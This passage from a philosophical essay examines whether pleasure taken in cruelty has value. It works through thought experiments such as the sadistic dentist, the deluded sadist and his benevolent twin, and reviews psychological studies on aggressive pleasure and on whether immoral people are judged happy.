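All these studies concern the disposition. They show that people who enjoy hurting others tend to do more of it, which supports the fourth entry in the account. To attribute any of the later harm to the pleasure itself, we need to know whether a particular episode of enjoyment makes the next act of aggression more likely. *Aggression's Longitudinal Links With Forecasted (and Felt) Aggressive Pleasure* (2026) comes closest to testing this. In three waves, 469 undergraduates predicted how pleasant an aggressive act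 would feel, committed one, and then reported how it had felt. The better it felt in one wave, the more aggressive they were in the next. *Affective Prediction Errors in Persistence and Escalation of Aggression* (2024) reports similar results from five online experiments with 4,607 participants. People often persisted with or escalated actions that had felt better than they expected, especially aggressive ones, although the surprise did not always explain more than how good the actions felt.

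In their review *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023) describe a bug-grinding experiment from their own laboratory in which they gave some participants a negative attitude towards the bugs. Those participants killed more bugs but did not enjoy it more, so harm can increase without extra pleasure causing it. The killing may also cause the pleasure. In an earlier experiment that they cite, people told to grind five bugs first showed a more favourable change in mood than people told to grind one first. Lobbestael and colleagues also warn that people who score high on sadism questionnaires do not always behave sadistically, and that the evidence linking personality to sadism is correlational.

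*Those who (enjoy to) hurt* (2024), a later study, used both laboratory tasks on the same 120 people, mostly women and students, who believed they were grinding bugs and blasting another participant with noise. The researchers measured pleasure before and after each task, which is better than asking only afterwards. Coldheartedness, one component of psychopathy, was associated with a rise in pleasure after the bug grinding. This supports the reply because it suggests that people who enjoy doing harm are often those whom sympathy is least likely to restrain.

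Even so, people who take pleasure in someone's suffering do not always wish him more of it. *The Pleasure of Revenge Predicts Both Vengeful and Benevolent Motivations* (Dyduch-Hazar, Mrozinski and Golec de Zavala, 2024) reports three studies with 860 participants, in which people who enjoyed revenge could be more inclined both to further revenge and to kindness towards the person who had provoked them. Perhaps they felt that they were now even. Revenge is a special case, since the victim has usually done something to earn it, but it is also one of the most common ways ordinary people enjoy hurting someone.

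On balance the evidence supports the claim that enjoying cruelty tends to lead to more cruelty, at least for acts like giving someone a blast of noise or a spoonful of hot sauce. It doesn't support Smart's stronger claim that sadists invariably do harm. The experimenters gave every participant a victim and a means of hurting him, so their results can't tell us how many people who enjoy the thought of suffering never cause any. Smart's explanation works only if the link has almost no exceptions, because he thinks we easily separate a thing from its effects once we have met some harmless examples. Most people have met a few, such as someone who relishes bad news about a rival but has never harmed him.

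### What the effects leave untouched

Even if the link were as strong as Smart believed, it would still be contingent, so it could fail in a particular case. A torturer may die in his sleep that night, before he can hurt anyone else or feel any remorse. If only later effects counted against his pleasure, nothing would count against it in this case, and it is hard to believe that our opinion of the pleasure should depend on when he dies.

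The reply also faces a difficulty when the bad effects do occur. Suppose the torturer's pleasure, valued at +10, causes him remorse worth −15 the next day. The overall value of his pleasure is then −5, and a hedonist can agree that he would have been better off without it. But the remorse offsets the pleasure's value without removing it, just as a £15 debt outweighs a £10 note without making the note worthless. The critic objects to the +10 itself, which stays the same however much harm we add.

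The appeal to character has the same problem when a hedonist makes it. If cruel dispositions are bad only because they lead to harm, then a cruel disposition that led to good would be a good one to have. Smart accepts this. He imagines a universe where, under the laws of psychology, a sadist's schemes always benefit other people, and he thinks its inhabitants would feel better disposed towards sadists. The same conclusion can follow without such strange laws. If Law's Sadistic Superhero works longer hours because he enjoys hurting villains, a hedonist should be pleased that he is a sadist. Some readers will find that sensible, while others will think it shows that the hedonist never shared their objection to cruelty.

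So the reply can't work by adding up harms. Its defender can instead explain away the critic's judgement about the +10 by showing that it was about something else, and that explanation can be tested.

### What the reply predicts

If harmful effects explain why cruel pleasure seems bad, it should stop seeming bad, or at least seem much less so, when we are sure that it has no such effects. The other explanations make different predictions:

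| What the judgement responds to | When it should fade |
|---|---|
| Harmful effects | The pleasure harms nobody, now or later |
| A cruel character that is bad in itself | We compare two equally cruel people, only one of whom feels pleasure |
| An undeserved benefit | The person is not to blame for his cruelty |
| What the pleasure is taken in | The person is just as pleased, but about something innocent |

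Smart's deluded sadist, who is alone in the universe and enjoys imagined torments, is meant to meet the first condition. But Smart's comparison with cheese makes the prediction less clear than it looks. Someone conditioned by electric shocks to find cheese disgusting would still feel disgust the day after the shocks stopped, even if he were told that a particular piece was safe. Likewise, if people still condemn cruel pleasure after being assured that it is harmless, Smart can say that their conditioning has outlasted its cause. He thinks we could undo it, as we could get over a distaste for cheese by repeatedly tasting it with something pleasant, but nobody has tested this with sadism.

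Most of us object far less to someone who laughs when a stranger slips on the ice than to a torturer who enjoys his work. This may be because pleasures like the first usually do less harm, or because the object of the pleasure matters and the stranger's misfortune is much smaller. To separate these explanations, we need a case in which someone enjoys a terrible misfortune harmlessly. Imagine a man who reads about ancient massacres because he delights in what the victims went through. He can't hurt them, he tells no one, and we can suppose that readers like him are no more dangerous than anybody else. If effects explain our judgement, we should mind his pleasure about as little as we mind the laughter.

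## Cases with the harmful effects removed

The man who delights in ancient massacres can't hurt anyone, but the victims did suffer, and some of our dislike of his pleasure may come from sympathy for them. Philosophers have devised cases that remove more than this one does. Each removes one possible influence on our judgement but usually leaves another.

### The sadistic dentist

In Fletcher's two torture cases, the torturer gets either 50 units of pleasure or none, but the act and the victim's pain are the same. Two of the influences that he thinks distort our view, the wrongness of the act and the pointlessness of the pain, therefore shouldn't affect which case we prefer. At most, the horror of the scene could make a small good in it hard to notice. But the torturer's character may differ between the cases. The torturer who feels pleasure must be someone who can enjoy torture, while the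 one who feels none may not be, since he could be a bored official.

Fletcher then gives a case in which causing pain is neither wrong nor pointless. Two dentists perform the same painful extraction to spare a patient future toothache. One secretly enjoys the patient's pain, and the other feels neither pleasure nor pain at it. The sadist works as gently as he can, so his enjoyment doesn't harm the patient. Fletcher finds it much less odd to call this dentist's pleasure good, and concludes that at least some malicious pleasures have final value. This conclusion also matters to people who reject hedonism, because even if the torturer's pleasure is worthless, it doesn't follow that all pleasure in another's pain is.

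He admits that some readers will still prefer the ordinary dentist. They may be responding to character, since only one of the two is a sadist. We can remove that difference by comparing the sadistic dentist with himself. Suppose that one afternoon a cold tablet dulls his feelings, and he watches a patient wince without the usual thrill. His character and his work are unchanged, but a hedonist has to say that the afternoon was slightly worse than usual. It is hard to feel strongly about this either way.

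Fletcher thinks we tolerate the dentist's pleasure because the pain is useful. But an extraction is over quickly and the patient has asked for it, so a critic could say we tolerate the pleasure because there is so little suffering for him to enjoy. To test this, we can keep the pain useful but make it much worse. Before anaesthetics, a naval surgeon might have amputated a sailor's leg to save his life, working as quickly and carefully as any other surgeon but privately relishing the screams. If his pleasure seems far worse than the dentist's, the usefulness of the pain can't have been what made the dentist's acceptable. A hedonist can answer that a taste for screams is a more dangerous trait than a taste for winces. That is probably true, so this case doesn't remove the influence of character either.

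### A sadist with no victims

Smart's case removes the suffering altogether. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he imagines a universe with only one sentient being, who falsely believes that there are others in agony and is delighted by the thought. Smart compares this universe with one that contains no sentient beings, and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false beliefs but is saddened by them. He thinks the deluded sadist's universe is the best of the three, because the sadist is happy and can do no harm.

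This is a direct answer to Moore, who preferred no universe at all to one full of cruel minds, and who found cruelty just as odious when the pain was imaginary. But neither of Smart's comparisons isolates the pleasure. The sadist's universe differs from the empty one by a whole conscious life, including its delusions and malice, and we might value or deplore any of these. The sadist and the sorrowful man differ in their cruelty and compassion as well as in their pleasure and pain, so someone who prefers the sorrowful man's universe may do so because they admire his compassion.

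It would be better to compare the sadist with himself, as we did with the dentist.

### Removing the pleasure and replacing it

Suppose that the deluded sadist loses his capacity for pleasure but still believes that others are in agony and still wants them to be. Is his universe better than it was? Suppose instead that his pleasure is just as strong and just as long as before, but he takes it in something innocent. Is his universe better in that case?

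It seems natural to answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Taking away the one thing he enjoys seems to achieve nothing, but it would surely be nicer if he enjoyed something else. As before, let V(c) be the value of the cruel pleasure and V(i) the value of an equal innocent one. Removing the cruel pleasure replaces V(c) with 0, which is an improvement only if V(c) is negative. Swapping it for the innocent pleasure is an improvement only if V(i) is greater than V(c). So someone who answers no and then yes is committed to 0 ≤ V(c) < V(i), which means that the cruel pleasure is worth less than the innocent one but isn't bad.

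The first answer still leaves it open whether the pleasure has a little value or none. To decide that, we have to ask whether removing it would make things worse or make no difference:

| Removing the cruel pleasure | Replacing it with an innocent one | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Makes things worse | Makes no difference | It is as good as any other: V(c) = V(i) > 0 |
| Makes things worse | Makes things better | It is good, but less good: 0 < V(c) < V(i) |
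| Makes no difference | Makes things better | It is worthless: V(c) = 0 |
| Makes things better | Makes things better | It is bad: V(c) < 0 |

Bentham's answers are in the first row and Broad's in the last. (The table assumes that we can add the value of the pleasure to the value of everything else. Moore would object that removing a slightly good pleasure might still improve the whole.)

We may be reluctant to take away the sadist's pleasure because we pity him, since it is all he has. To avoid this, we can suppose that he also enjoys warmth, daydreams and tunes he makes up, and that he loses only the cruel pleasure. Anyone who only now thinks the loss improves his universe was probably feeling sorry for him before, and may have been thinking more about what was good for him than about what was good.

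The second question does not isolate cruelty, because an innocent pleasure might also be less deluded. If the sadist turns from his imagined victims to a tune, he spends less of his life dwelling on something false. We can avoid this problem by comparing him with a benevolent twin in another universe, who also falsely believes that other people exist. The twin thinks these people are blissfully happy, and he enjoys their bliss as much as the sadist enjoys his victims' torment. Neither can help or harm anyone. The two universes contain the same amount of pleasure, so a hedonist has to be indifferent between them.

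Most of us would find that difficult. Smart can say that we prefer the twin out of habit, since in our world people who delight in others' happiness tend to be kind to them, and nothing in the case rules this out. But he can't use his verdict that the sadist's universe is better than an empty one to support full-value hedonism, because someone who thinks the sadist's pleasure is worth half as much as the twin's can agree with it. The verdict does count against Moore's view of the cruel minds, if we accept it.

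### Ill will without harm

Smart's deluded sadist has no victims, but he would like to have some. Chappell's cases help to show how much this desire matters, because they change the sadists' motives while keeping their pleasure the same. They are less pure than Smart's case, since someone really is being tortured in them. The malice made Chappell want to switch the pleasure off. He argues that a pleasant feeling isn't bad in itself, whatever causes it, but that being in favour of suffering is always inappropriate.

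His contrast between wanting people to suffer and merely getting pleasure from their suffering also applies in Smart's universe. We can imagine two solitary, deluded men who both believe that others are in torment and feel the same warm glow at the thought. The first wants the others to suffer. The second is appalled and would rescue them if he could, and he finds the glow embarrassing, like a fit of giggles at a funeral. It would seem a pity, or at least no improvement, if his glow faded and his distress stayed the same. If we object only to the first man's pleasure, then a pleasant feeling that accompanies the thought of someone's misery is objectionable only if the man welcomes the misery.

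Someone who thinks that a pleasure's value depends only on how it feels has to rate the two men's pleasures equally if they feel the same. But he could share Chappell's doubt that a feeling can be separated from the ill will behind it, and say that the first man would feel something different without his malice. In that case the two men don't have the same pleasure, so the example doesn't compare like with like.

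A reader who commented on Chappell's post suggested two further variations. In the first, someone tricks the malicious sadists by having an actor pretend to be in agony. Would it still be good to switch off their pleasure? Moore would have to treat this like the original case, because the sadists' state of mind is the same. Some people may mind the pleasure much less once they know the victim is an actor. They could be reacting to harm, as Smart thinks, but switching off the pleasure in the original case didn't help the real victim, who couldn't tell whether anyone was enjoying her agony. Perhaps they think that enjoying a real person's agony wrongs or insults her even if she never finds out. They would then be objecting to a relation between the pleasure and its victim, which no case with an imaginary victim can test.

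In the second variation, the only way to prevent the sadists' pleasure is to torture another innocent person. The reader found this perverse even if there were a colossal number of sadists. Yet if each sadist's pleasure is worth −1 and the second torture −100, then with 101 sadists the second torture would prevent more badness than it caused. This reverses the Coliseum sum and is a problem for critics who say that cruel pleasure is positively bad. They can answer it as hedonists answer the Coliseum case, by limiting how small amounts add up or by appealing to rights, but then they can't consistently use that case against hedonism. Someone who thinks that cruel pleasure is worth little or nothing doesn't face this problem, because on that view the pleasure isn't bad and preventing it prevents no evil.

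### Can introspection settle it?

Someone who has considered all these cases may still think the sadist's delight is worth less than his twin's. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu gives a reason to distrust that judgement. He argues that people have disagreed so widely about morality that most of our ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. One of his examples is from the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer presents the hangings as a minor incident in a happy ending. Sinhababu concludes that we should keep only the moral beliefs we can trace to a reliable source.

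He thinks there is one such source, introspection on what our experiences are like. Just as we notice that an experience of lemon yellow is bright when we attend to it, we notice that pleasure is good when we attend to it. Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023) generalises from this by comparing pleasure with sound. Once I have found that my experiences of sound have volume, I should expect yours to have it too. In the same way, I should expect pleasure to be good whoever feels it, including the sadist.

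Sinhababu attributes the judgment that some pleasures are not good to our emotions. A person who feels disgust or guilt about sex may come to believe that sexual pleasure is bad, although introspection alone would lead him to think it good. A hedonist can say that our horror at a sadist likewise leads us to believe that the sadist's pleasure is bad. Sinhababu expects the horror to remain even if we accept his argument. He says hedonism will still feel wrong, much as an optical illusion looks the same after we know the truth.

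As evidence that unpleasant feelings influence moral beliefs, he cites experiments in which people judged actions more harshly when the room smelled bad or the questionnaire had annoying typography. But influences like these would make us harsher about both the sadist and his twin, so they can't explain why we rank one case below the other. Disgust could explain that difference only if it were disgust at the malicious pleasure in particular. It may well be, but we can't call that disgust a distortion without assuming that the malice of the pleasure doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute.

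Sinhababu would reply that he doesn't assume this, because the extent of moral disagreement already shows that our emotions are poor guides. That answer is consistent, but it requires us to discard nearly all our moral judgements, not only the awkward one the hedonist set out to explain away. For example, we would have to give up the belief that there is anything wrong with torture beyond the pain it causes and the pleasure it prevents.

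It is also unclear how much we could learn about cruel pleasure through introspection. Most people can introspect on a mild case, such as enjoying a rival's bad review, and notice that it feels good. But Sinhababu describes pleasure as a very thin quality that normally comes mixed with other experiences, and Broad's complaint was about the mixture. To answer him, we would have to learn through introspection that this quality keeps its value in every mixture, and noticing that the review felt good doesn't show that.

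### Feeling good and being good

Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, objects to the lemon yellow comparison itself. He imagines a conversation with a nihilist, who thinks nothing is good or bad. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that he could hardly be mistaken about how it feels, but he doesn't agree that it *is* good. "Feels good" describes an experience, while "is good" means that we have reason to promote it.

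Brightness is part of what it is like to see yellow, so we can find it by attending to the experience. If goodness is something beyond the natural world, it isn't part of what pleasure is like. Carlsmith points out that such goodness could belong to eating bricks instead. Pleasure would still feel the same, and we would be just as sure that it was good.

Sinhababu thinks that goodness is part of the natural world and is identical to pleasure, as water is to H₂O. If so, anyone who is aware of pleasure is aware of goodness. But we still need a reason to believe that goodness is pleasure, and Carlsmith doubts that we can discover this by attending to the pleasantness of a hot bath. He makes this point against Rawlette, whose argument depends on her definition of "good" and not on any special power of introspection.

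Sinhababu has a separate argument that goodness is pleasure. He holds that feelings such as hope and horror represent the world, and do so accurately when they resemble what they are about, as "vroom vroom" resembles the noise of a car. Hope is pleasant, so it is accurate when it is about pleasure. Someone can reject this theory of accuracy and still trust introspection completely, which suggests that Carlsmith is right about what the conclusion depends on.

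Sinhababu says that a person who is delighted by the outbreak of a war misrepresents it, because delight is pleasant and the war will bring suffering. By the same reasoning, a torturer who is delighted by his victim's pain has an inaccurate feeling. So a hedonist can fault cruel pleasure for something other than its effects. But since hedonists think only pain is bad in itself, the inaccuracy doesn't reduce the pleasure's value.

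Carlsmith also describes a physicist, Phoebe, who has gone to great lengths to declare that she must never be put in an experience machine. A neighbour, convinced that only pleasure and pain matter, drugs her and puts her in one, where she will have more pleasure than before. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees this and is sure it is wrong, however much she enjoys it. Wendell also thinks the pleasure of his hot bath is good. According to Carlsmith, introspection gives Wendell no reason to keep his belief about the bath while giving up his belief about Phoebe.

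If that is right, we are as entitled to prefer the benevolent twin to the sadist as we are to think that pleasure is good. This doesn't show that either judgement is true. Carlsmith grants that people are unusually confident that pleasure is good, and a hedonist may want to let that confidence decide between the two judgements. But we can keep both if cruel pleasure has some value, though less than innocent pleasure. We would then give up only Bentham's claim that the two pleasures are equal in value.

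### Whom people call happy

Smart preferred the sadist's universe because the sadist is happy. But a few pages earlier in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he says that "happy" is partly evaluative, so that when we call someone happy, we partly express approval of his state of mind. If so, anyone who disapproves of the sadist's delight could refuse to call him happy, and Smart would do better to say only that the sadist is enjoying himself. Smart thinks that even Moore would call the sadist happy. Psychologists can test whether ordinary people would too.

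Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, in *True Happiness* (2017), gave people descriptions of characters who felt good nearly all the time, rarely felt bad and were very satisfied with their lives. In one pair of descriptions, a nurse feels this way because she gives sick children vitamins in one version and because she poisons them in the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants agreed less strongly that the immoral characters were happy, averaging 5.44 against 6.34 for the moral ones. The gap was about the same (5.63 against 6.48) when other participants saw both versions together, which made it hard to miss that only the morality had changed. The effect was no smaller among people who did research on happiness than among others.

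Participants may not have believed that the immoral characters felt so good. To check this, Phillips and colleagues asked some people whether a character was happy and others whether the character felt good. Immorality lowered the ratings for "happy" from 6.59 to 5.87 but made almost no difference to the ratings for "feels good" (6.60 against 6.57). Dislike of the characters doesn't explain the results very well either. In another study, participants rated a white supremacist terrorist as happier than a shallow liar who used people to get ahead (5.74 against 5.23), although a separate group had judged the terrorist's life to be much worse morally. Phillips and colleagues concluded that morality is part of the ordinary concept of happiness.

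Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, looked at the same data and found that the averages were misleading. Of the participants who rated both a moral and an immoral character, 67 per cent gave the two the same happiness score. The figure was about 80 per cent for the nurse but only 50 per cent for an uncle who rapes his niece. Some of those who gave the uncle a lower score explained that he must be sick or secretly fighting inner demons. They seemed to be rejecting the story's description of his state of mind.

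Kneer and Haybron wrote new stories about wrongs that the character's own society accepted, because people can more easily imagine someone committing such wrongs with an untroubled mind. One compared a cheerful slaveholder in the American South with an equally cheerful doctor, and another compared a warrior who tortures captives with a merciful trader. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad characters as equally happy. When asked directly how the word is used, about four in five also said that "happy" described only a person's state of mind.

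In a later study, *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron gave 283 people similar stories and also asked whether each character led a good life. Immorality had a fairly small effect on the average rating for happiness (0.36 standard deviations) but a large effect on the rating for a good life (1.02 standard deviations). Most people thought the slaveholder was no less happy than the doctor but that his life was less good.

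These results make it less likely that people object to cruel pleasure because they can't bring themselves to admit that the torturer is enjoying himself. If that were the reason, they should also have denied that the poisoner felt good, but they didn't. People can recognise a wicked person's pleasure while disapproving of her, so the hedonist will need to find some other mistake in their judgement.

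But none of the experiments measured whether participants thought the pleasure itself was good. A participant may have rated the poisoner's happiness 7 out of 7 and found it repellent, or rated it 3 and still thought that whatever pleasure she felt was worth having. The answers about a good life don't settle the matter either, because a life contains more than pleasure. The slaveholder's life could be worse than the doctor's because of what he did to his slaves, even if the two men's pleasures were equally valuable.

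The experiments do give Smart some support in another way, because they show how often people refuse to accept the facts given in a story. When Phillips and colleagues showed participants both versions of a character, they also asked whether each character felt good, rarely felt bad and was satisfied with life. The story had stated all of this plainly, yet 95 of the 279 participants gave at least one wrong answer. If a third of people won't accept that a child-poisoner or a rapist is contented, some readers of Smart's case probably won't accept that his sadist has nobody to hurt, and may go on picturing a dangerous man.

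This wouldn't be hard to test. Researchers could describe the deluded sadist and his benevolent twin, check that participants accepted that each was alone in his universe, and then ask about removing the sadist's pleasure and about replacing it with the twin's. If the people who passed the check no longer preferred the twin, that would be good evidence that their preference had depended on imagined harm. If they still preferred him, Smart could attribute the preference to conditioning that outlasts the belief in harm, but he would need independent evidence for that.

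## Whether cruel pleasure benefits the person who feels it

Most people in Kneer and Haybron's study called a cheerful slaveholder happy, but that doesn't settle whether his pleasure adds to his well-being. The question matters a great deal to utilitarians, who judge outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being. If sadistic pleasure didn't benefit the sadist, it couldn't offset the victim's suffering, however large the crowd in the Coliseum grew. A utilitarian who could show that sadists don't benefit would also have an answer to the Sadistic Superhero.

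### Scarre's argument from self-respect

The philosopher Geoffrey Scarre (1996), in *Utilitarianism*, tried to show exactly this. He doesn't deny that cruel people enjoy themselves. He quotes Genghis Khan on the joy of conquering one's enemies and seeing their families in tears, and he grants that by Mongol standards the Khan's life was going very well. But he thinks such a man harms himself as well as his victims. Law sets out the argument in steps:

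1. Self-respect is an essential part of well-being.
2. Nobody can respect himself without respecting others.
3. Anyone who gets satisfaction from sadism fails to respect others.
4. So a gain in sadistic satisfaction can't be a gain in well-being.

For premise 1, Scarre draws on Rawls, who counted self-respect among the things every rational person wants. A man who thinks he is worthless gets little out of health or money, and may drink to avoid thinking about his worthlessness. For premise 2, Scarre argues that I deserve respect because of my humanity, which I share with everyone else. If I think it is fine to throw a human being to the lions for fun, I have to admit that there would be nothing very wrong with throwing me to them. The argument concerns attitudes more than deeds, so Scarre applies it even to Smart's deluded sadist and to people who enjoy films of simulated cruelty.

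Scarre himself raises the obvious objection that a cruel person may have self-respect. A racist sheriff in Alabama, an example he takes from James Baldwin, may respect himself for being white, and abusing black people may even raise his opinion of himself. Scarre compares the sheriff to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who take shadows for real things because they know no better. He thinks that if the sheriff could imagine the lives of the people he despises, he would discover sympathy, affection and a deeper kind of self-respect.

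Law accepts that the sheriff may be missing a lot, but it doesn't follow that he has no self-respect or gains nothing from his pleasures. He may respect himself for being honest in business and good to his family. A kind character may also be the best one for a person's own well-being, but someone who lacks it can still benefit from what he enjoys.

In *Scarre on Evil Pleasures*, Upton presents Scarre with a dilemma. Sadistic pleasure may undermine the sadist's self-respect only partly, which Upton finds plausible, but then the sadist may still be better off overall. If the pleasure adds 10 to his well-being and the damage to his self-respect subtracts 4, a utilitarian still has a net gain of 6 to weigh against the victim's pain. Alternatively, the pleasure may destroy his self-respect and with it any chance of happiness. Upton thinks that Scarre can get this result only by stipulating it,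 and that a utilitarian has no reason to accept the stipulation. It would also imply that the sadist, having no self-respect, can't benefit even from a hot bath.

In his answer to Upton, Scarre distinguishes happiness from pleasure. The sadist enjoys the suffering of people whose qualities are essentially the same as his own, so he implicitly insults those qualities in himself. He therefore can't respect himself as a human being, and Scarre thinks that pleasures that demean him can't add to his happiness, however much he enjoys them. Scarre would extend the argument to cruelty to animals, since they share our capacity to suffer.

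This makes the conclusion more than a stipulation, but the argument now needs "self-respect" to mean two different things. If it means a sense of one's own worth, premise 1 is plausible, because people without that sense tend to be miserable, but the sheriff has plenty of it. If it means valuing in oneself what one values in everybody, the sheriff does lack it, but he needn't be miserable, and Scarre's reasons for thinking self-respect essential to well-being no longer apply. The argument also doesn't help Bentham, because Scarre says outright that pleasure is not all that matters. A utilitarian who follows Scarre has to give up hedonism and tell some contented people that they are wrong about their own happiness.

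### Three people near a torture

Law suggests testing whether an enjoyment benefits someone by comparing two lives that are alike except that only one contains that enjoyment. He then imagines three people near a public torture. A decent man sees it and feels sick. A sadist sees it and enjoys it. Another sadist, who would have enjoyed it too, walks past without noticing.

Law is willing to grant that the decent man is the best off of the three, because a kind character gives him access to more sources of well-being in the long run, though Law isn't sure that anyone has proved this. Both sadists lack that advantage. The one who walked past also missed the pleasure of watching, so Law concludes that he is the worst off.

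One objection is that watching the torture feeds the watcher's sadism and takes him further from the better pleasures he could have had. Law replies by supposing that both sadists are already as hardened as they can be, so one more afternoon makes no difference. Adrian Piper would probably not accept this. In *The Problem of Moral Motivation*, Piper argues that satisfying sadistic desires is always self-destructive, and at least as destructive as being harmed is for a victim. But Piper uses "sadistic" only for people who enjoy inflicting suffering themselves, so the claim may not cover a man who only watches. Even if it does, the pleasure could still be worth something to him, though the damage would count against it.

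A critic can avoid relying on damage by adopting what Derek Parfit called an objective list theory, on which some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. White, writing about self-interest and education, mentions sadistic pleasure, along with being slandered or deceived, among the things such a theory might count as bad for a person. If so, the enjoyment itself makes the sadist who watched worse off than the one who walked past.

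Law challenges anyone who says that cruel pleasure doesn't benefit the person who feels it to give a reason. He argues that sadistic pleasure does not feel significantly different from the pleasure of good company or a good book, and that pointing to its immoral origin begs the question. But Law also begs the question, because he assumes that only a difference in how the pleasures feel could matter. Anyone who thinks that slander harms a person who never hears of it already rejects that assumption.

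Playford tries to supply the reason Law asks for. He thinks we can't judge a pleasure apart from its source. Pleasure ought to accompany good things, so when a man enjoys giving to charity, his capacity for pleasure is working as it should. Playford calls this a virtuous pleasure and thinks it is good in itself, although nobody can have it without pursuing some other good. When a man enjoys a torture, his capacity for pleasure is malfunctioning because he is enjoying the wrong sort of thing. Playford calls this an evil pleasure and concludes that it isn't good for us. His account also applies where nobody does wrong, since someone who has to kill a badly injured animal ought not to enjoy it.

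As further support, he cites experiments on rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The rats pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour to stimulate themselves, ignoring food and water even when they were hungry and thirsty. Experimenters had to unhook some to stop them starving. Human patients also stimulated themselves repeatedly and protested when someone disconnected them. Playford finds it obvious that living like this for long would be bad for us, though a hedonist must apparently call it an excellent life. Law can agree that such a life would be bad, because he distinguishes whether a life full of some pleasure would be good from whether each episode of that pleasure adds anything, so each press of the lever may do a little good even if the life as a whole is poor.

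A malfunction can also benefit the person who has it. Suppose a small stroke leaves a man delighted by the hum of his refrigerator. His evenings are better, even though his brain is damaged. Playford could reply that the hum is harmless and torture isn't, but then he is objecting to the torture rather than the malfunction. His most persuasive example is the rapist's pleasure, which strikes him as something bad over and above the rape. Many people will agree, but they may only mean that the pleasure makes the world worse, which leaves open whether it benefits the rapist.

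### Taking the pleasure away

Suppose a torture victim's sister wants to punish the torturer. She slips him a drug that stops him from enjoying torture for an afternoon. It causes him no discomfort, and he tortures as much as usual. Has she made him worse off?

It seems that she has, at least a little. But if cruel pleasure doesn't benefit the person who feels it, she has taken nothing of value from him and her revenge has failed. If it is positively bad for him, as it is on the list White describes, she has done him a favour. Both conclusions are hard to believe, which is perhaps the best reason to think that sadists do benefit. Chappell can accept this and still think it good to switch off the sadists' pleasure, since losing it can be bad for them and still make the world better.

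On a rival explanation, the torturer seems worse off only because he wanted to enjoy his afternoon and the sister prevented it. Perhaps the pleasure had no value for him beyond his wanting it. To decide between the two explanations, we need cases in which someone feels pleasure he didn't want, or gets what he wanted but feels no pleasure.

In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies describes a drug addict with an unlimited supply and a wrist device that gives him a dose at the press of a button. He satisfies his regular cravings at once, but takes no pleasure in the drug or in the thought of it. Pallies thinks he is no better off than someone who has neither the cravings nor the drug. We can make the addict a torturer by supposing that the button hurts a stranger. He presses it when he feels the urge, the urge goes away, and he feels nothing. It is hard to see what he has gained. If he felt a thrill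 each time, he would at least be getting something out of it. A defender of the rival explanation may say that an urge is the wrong sort of wanting, and that the other torturer was keen on his work. But being keen on something usually involves taking pleasure in it, so this reply reintroduces pleasure into the explanation.

The torturer might also miss a pleasure he wasn't hoping for. For example, he expects a day of paperwork but hears a scream through the wall, which would have thrilled him without the drug. His day is duller than it would have been, even though he hadn't been looking forward to a thrill. On an attitudinal theory, wanting is part of what pleasure is, so he would have wanted the thrill as soon as he felt it. In that case, the two explanations are nearly the same.

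Whichever explanation is right, the sister has still made the torturer worse off. To deny this, Scarre and Playford would have to say that neither enjoying himself nor getting what he wants does him any good. He may not mind what she did, since he may blame the weather for his flat afternoon. This is our reply if they object that we are confusing what he would mind with what is bad for him.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, reaches the same conclusion from our anger at such people. He borrows Feldman's example of a terrorist who hates children, devotes his life to making them suffer, and succeeds. Like Goldstein, Heathwood thinks our outrage at this injustice makes sense only if the terrorist really is doing well. Some of our anger may be only at his escaping punishment, but most of us would be angrier still to hear that he was enjoying his retirement.

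Heathwood also points out that we rank lives on several scales, including virtue, dignity and achievement as well as well-being. That would explain why people can think a slaveholder is happy and still rate his life as less good than the doctor's. It is also compatible with Scarre's observation that the sadist degrades himself, since the sadist's life may lack dignity without his being any worse off.

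### If the suffering itself is good for him

Everyone so far has asked whether the sadist gains from his pleasure. On Pallies's theory he also gains from his victim's pain. Pallies holds that if a person is disposed to take pleasure in something, then that thing is itself good for the person, in addition to the pleasure. By taking pleasure in something he means having a pleasant experience that represents it. His own examples are harmless ones, such as owning a cat. But suppose that a sadist's pleasure is worth *p* to him and the suffering he would enjoy is worth *q*:

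| What happens | What the sadist gains |
|---|---|
| He watches a real torture and enjoys it | *p* + *q* |
| He watches an actor, believes it is real and enjoys it | *p* |
| He walks past a real torture without noticing | *q* |
| Nobody suffers and he enjoys nothing | 0 |

Surprisingly, Pallies's reasoning implies that the torture is good even for the sadist who walks past without knowing about it. Pallies describes an inexperienced violinist who would love to have a captive audience. If the guests at a party are listening, he thinks this is very good for her even if she never finds out. The sadist who walks past is still worse off than the sadist who watches, as Law said. But the decent man is now the worst off, at least for that afternoon, because Pallies also holds that things we are disposed to take displeasure in are bad for us. The decent man suffers from his own distress, and the torture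 itself is a further misfortune for him.

A hedonist thinks the sadist gains just as much from an actor as from a real victim. On Pallies's theory, he gains more from the real victim, and if someone secretly freed her and put an actor in her place, he would be worse off without ever knowing it. The theory also implies that in the Coliseum case, people who stayed at home would benefit if they would have enjoyed the show. A utilitarian who accepted this theory would therefore count even more benefit against the victim's agony.

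Some will take this as a good reason to reject the theory. Pallies could restrict it instead, since he notes that a theory like his can exclude objects that are too trivial or too remote from the person's life, although he would rather avoid such exceptions. An exception for cruelty would remove *q* but leave *p*, because Pallies is confident that pleasure itself is good for us whatever we say about its objects.

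### Better for him without being better

Even if the sadist benefits, we can deny that this makes the world better. In *Conscientious Sadism*, Chappell allows that sadism may well raise a sadist's welfare, but suggests that gains from such "illicit interests" might carry no moral weight. We would then count innocent gains in full and gains from cruelty as zero when adding up everyone's gains and losses, so the Coliseum total would stay at −100 however many spectators there are. The sadist's other interests would keep their full weight, so his toothache would matter as much as anyone's.

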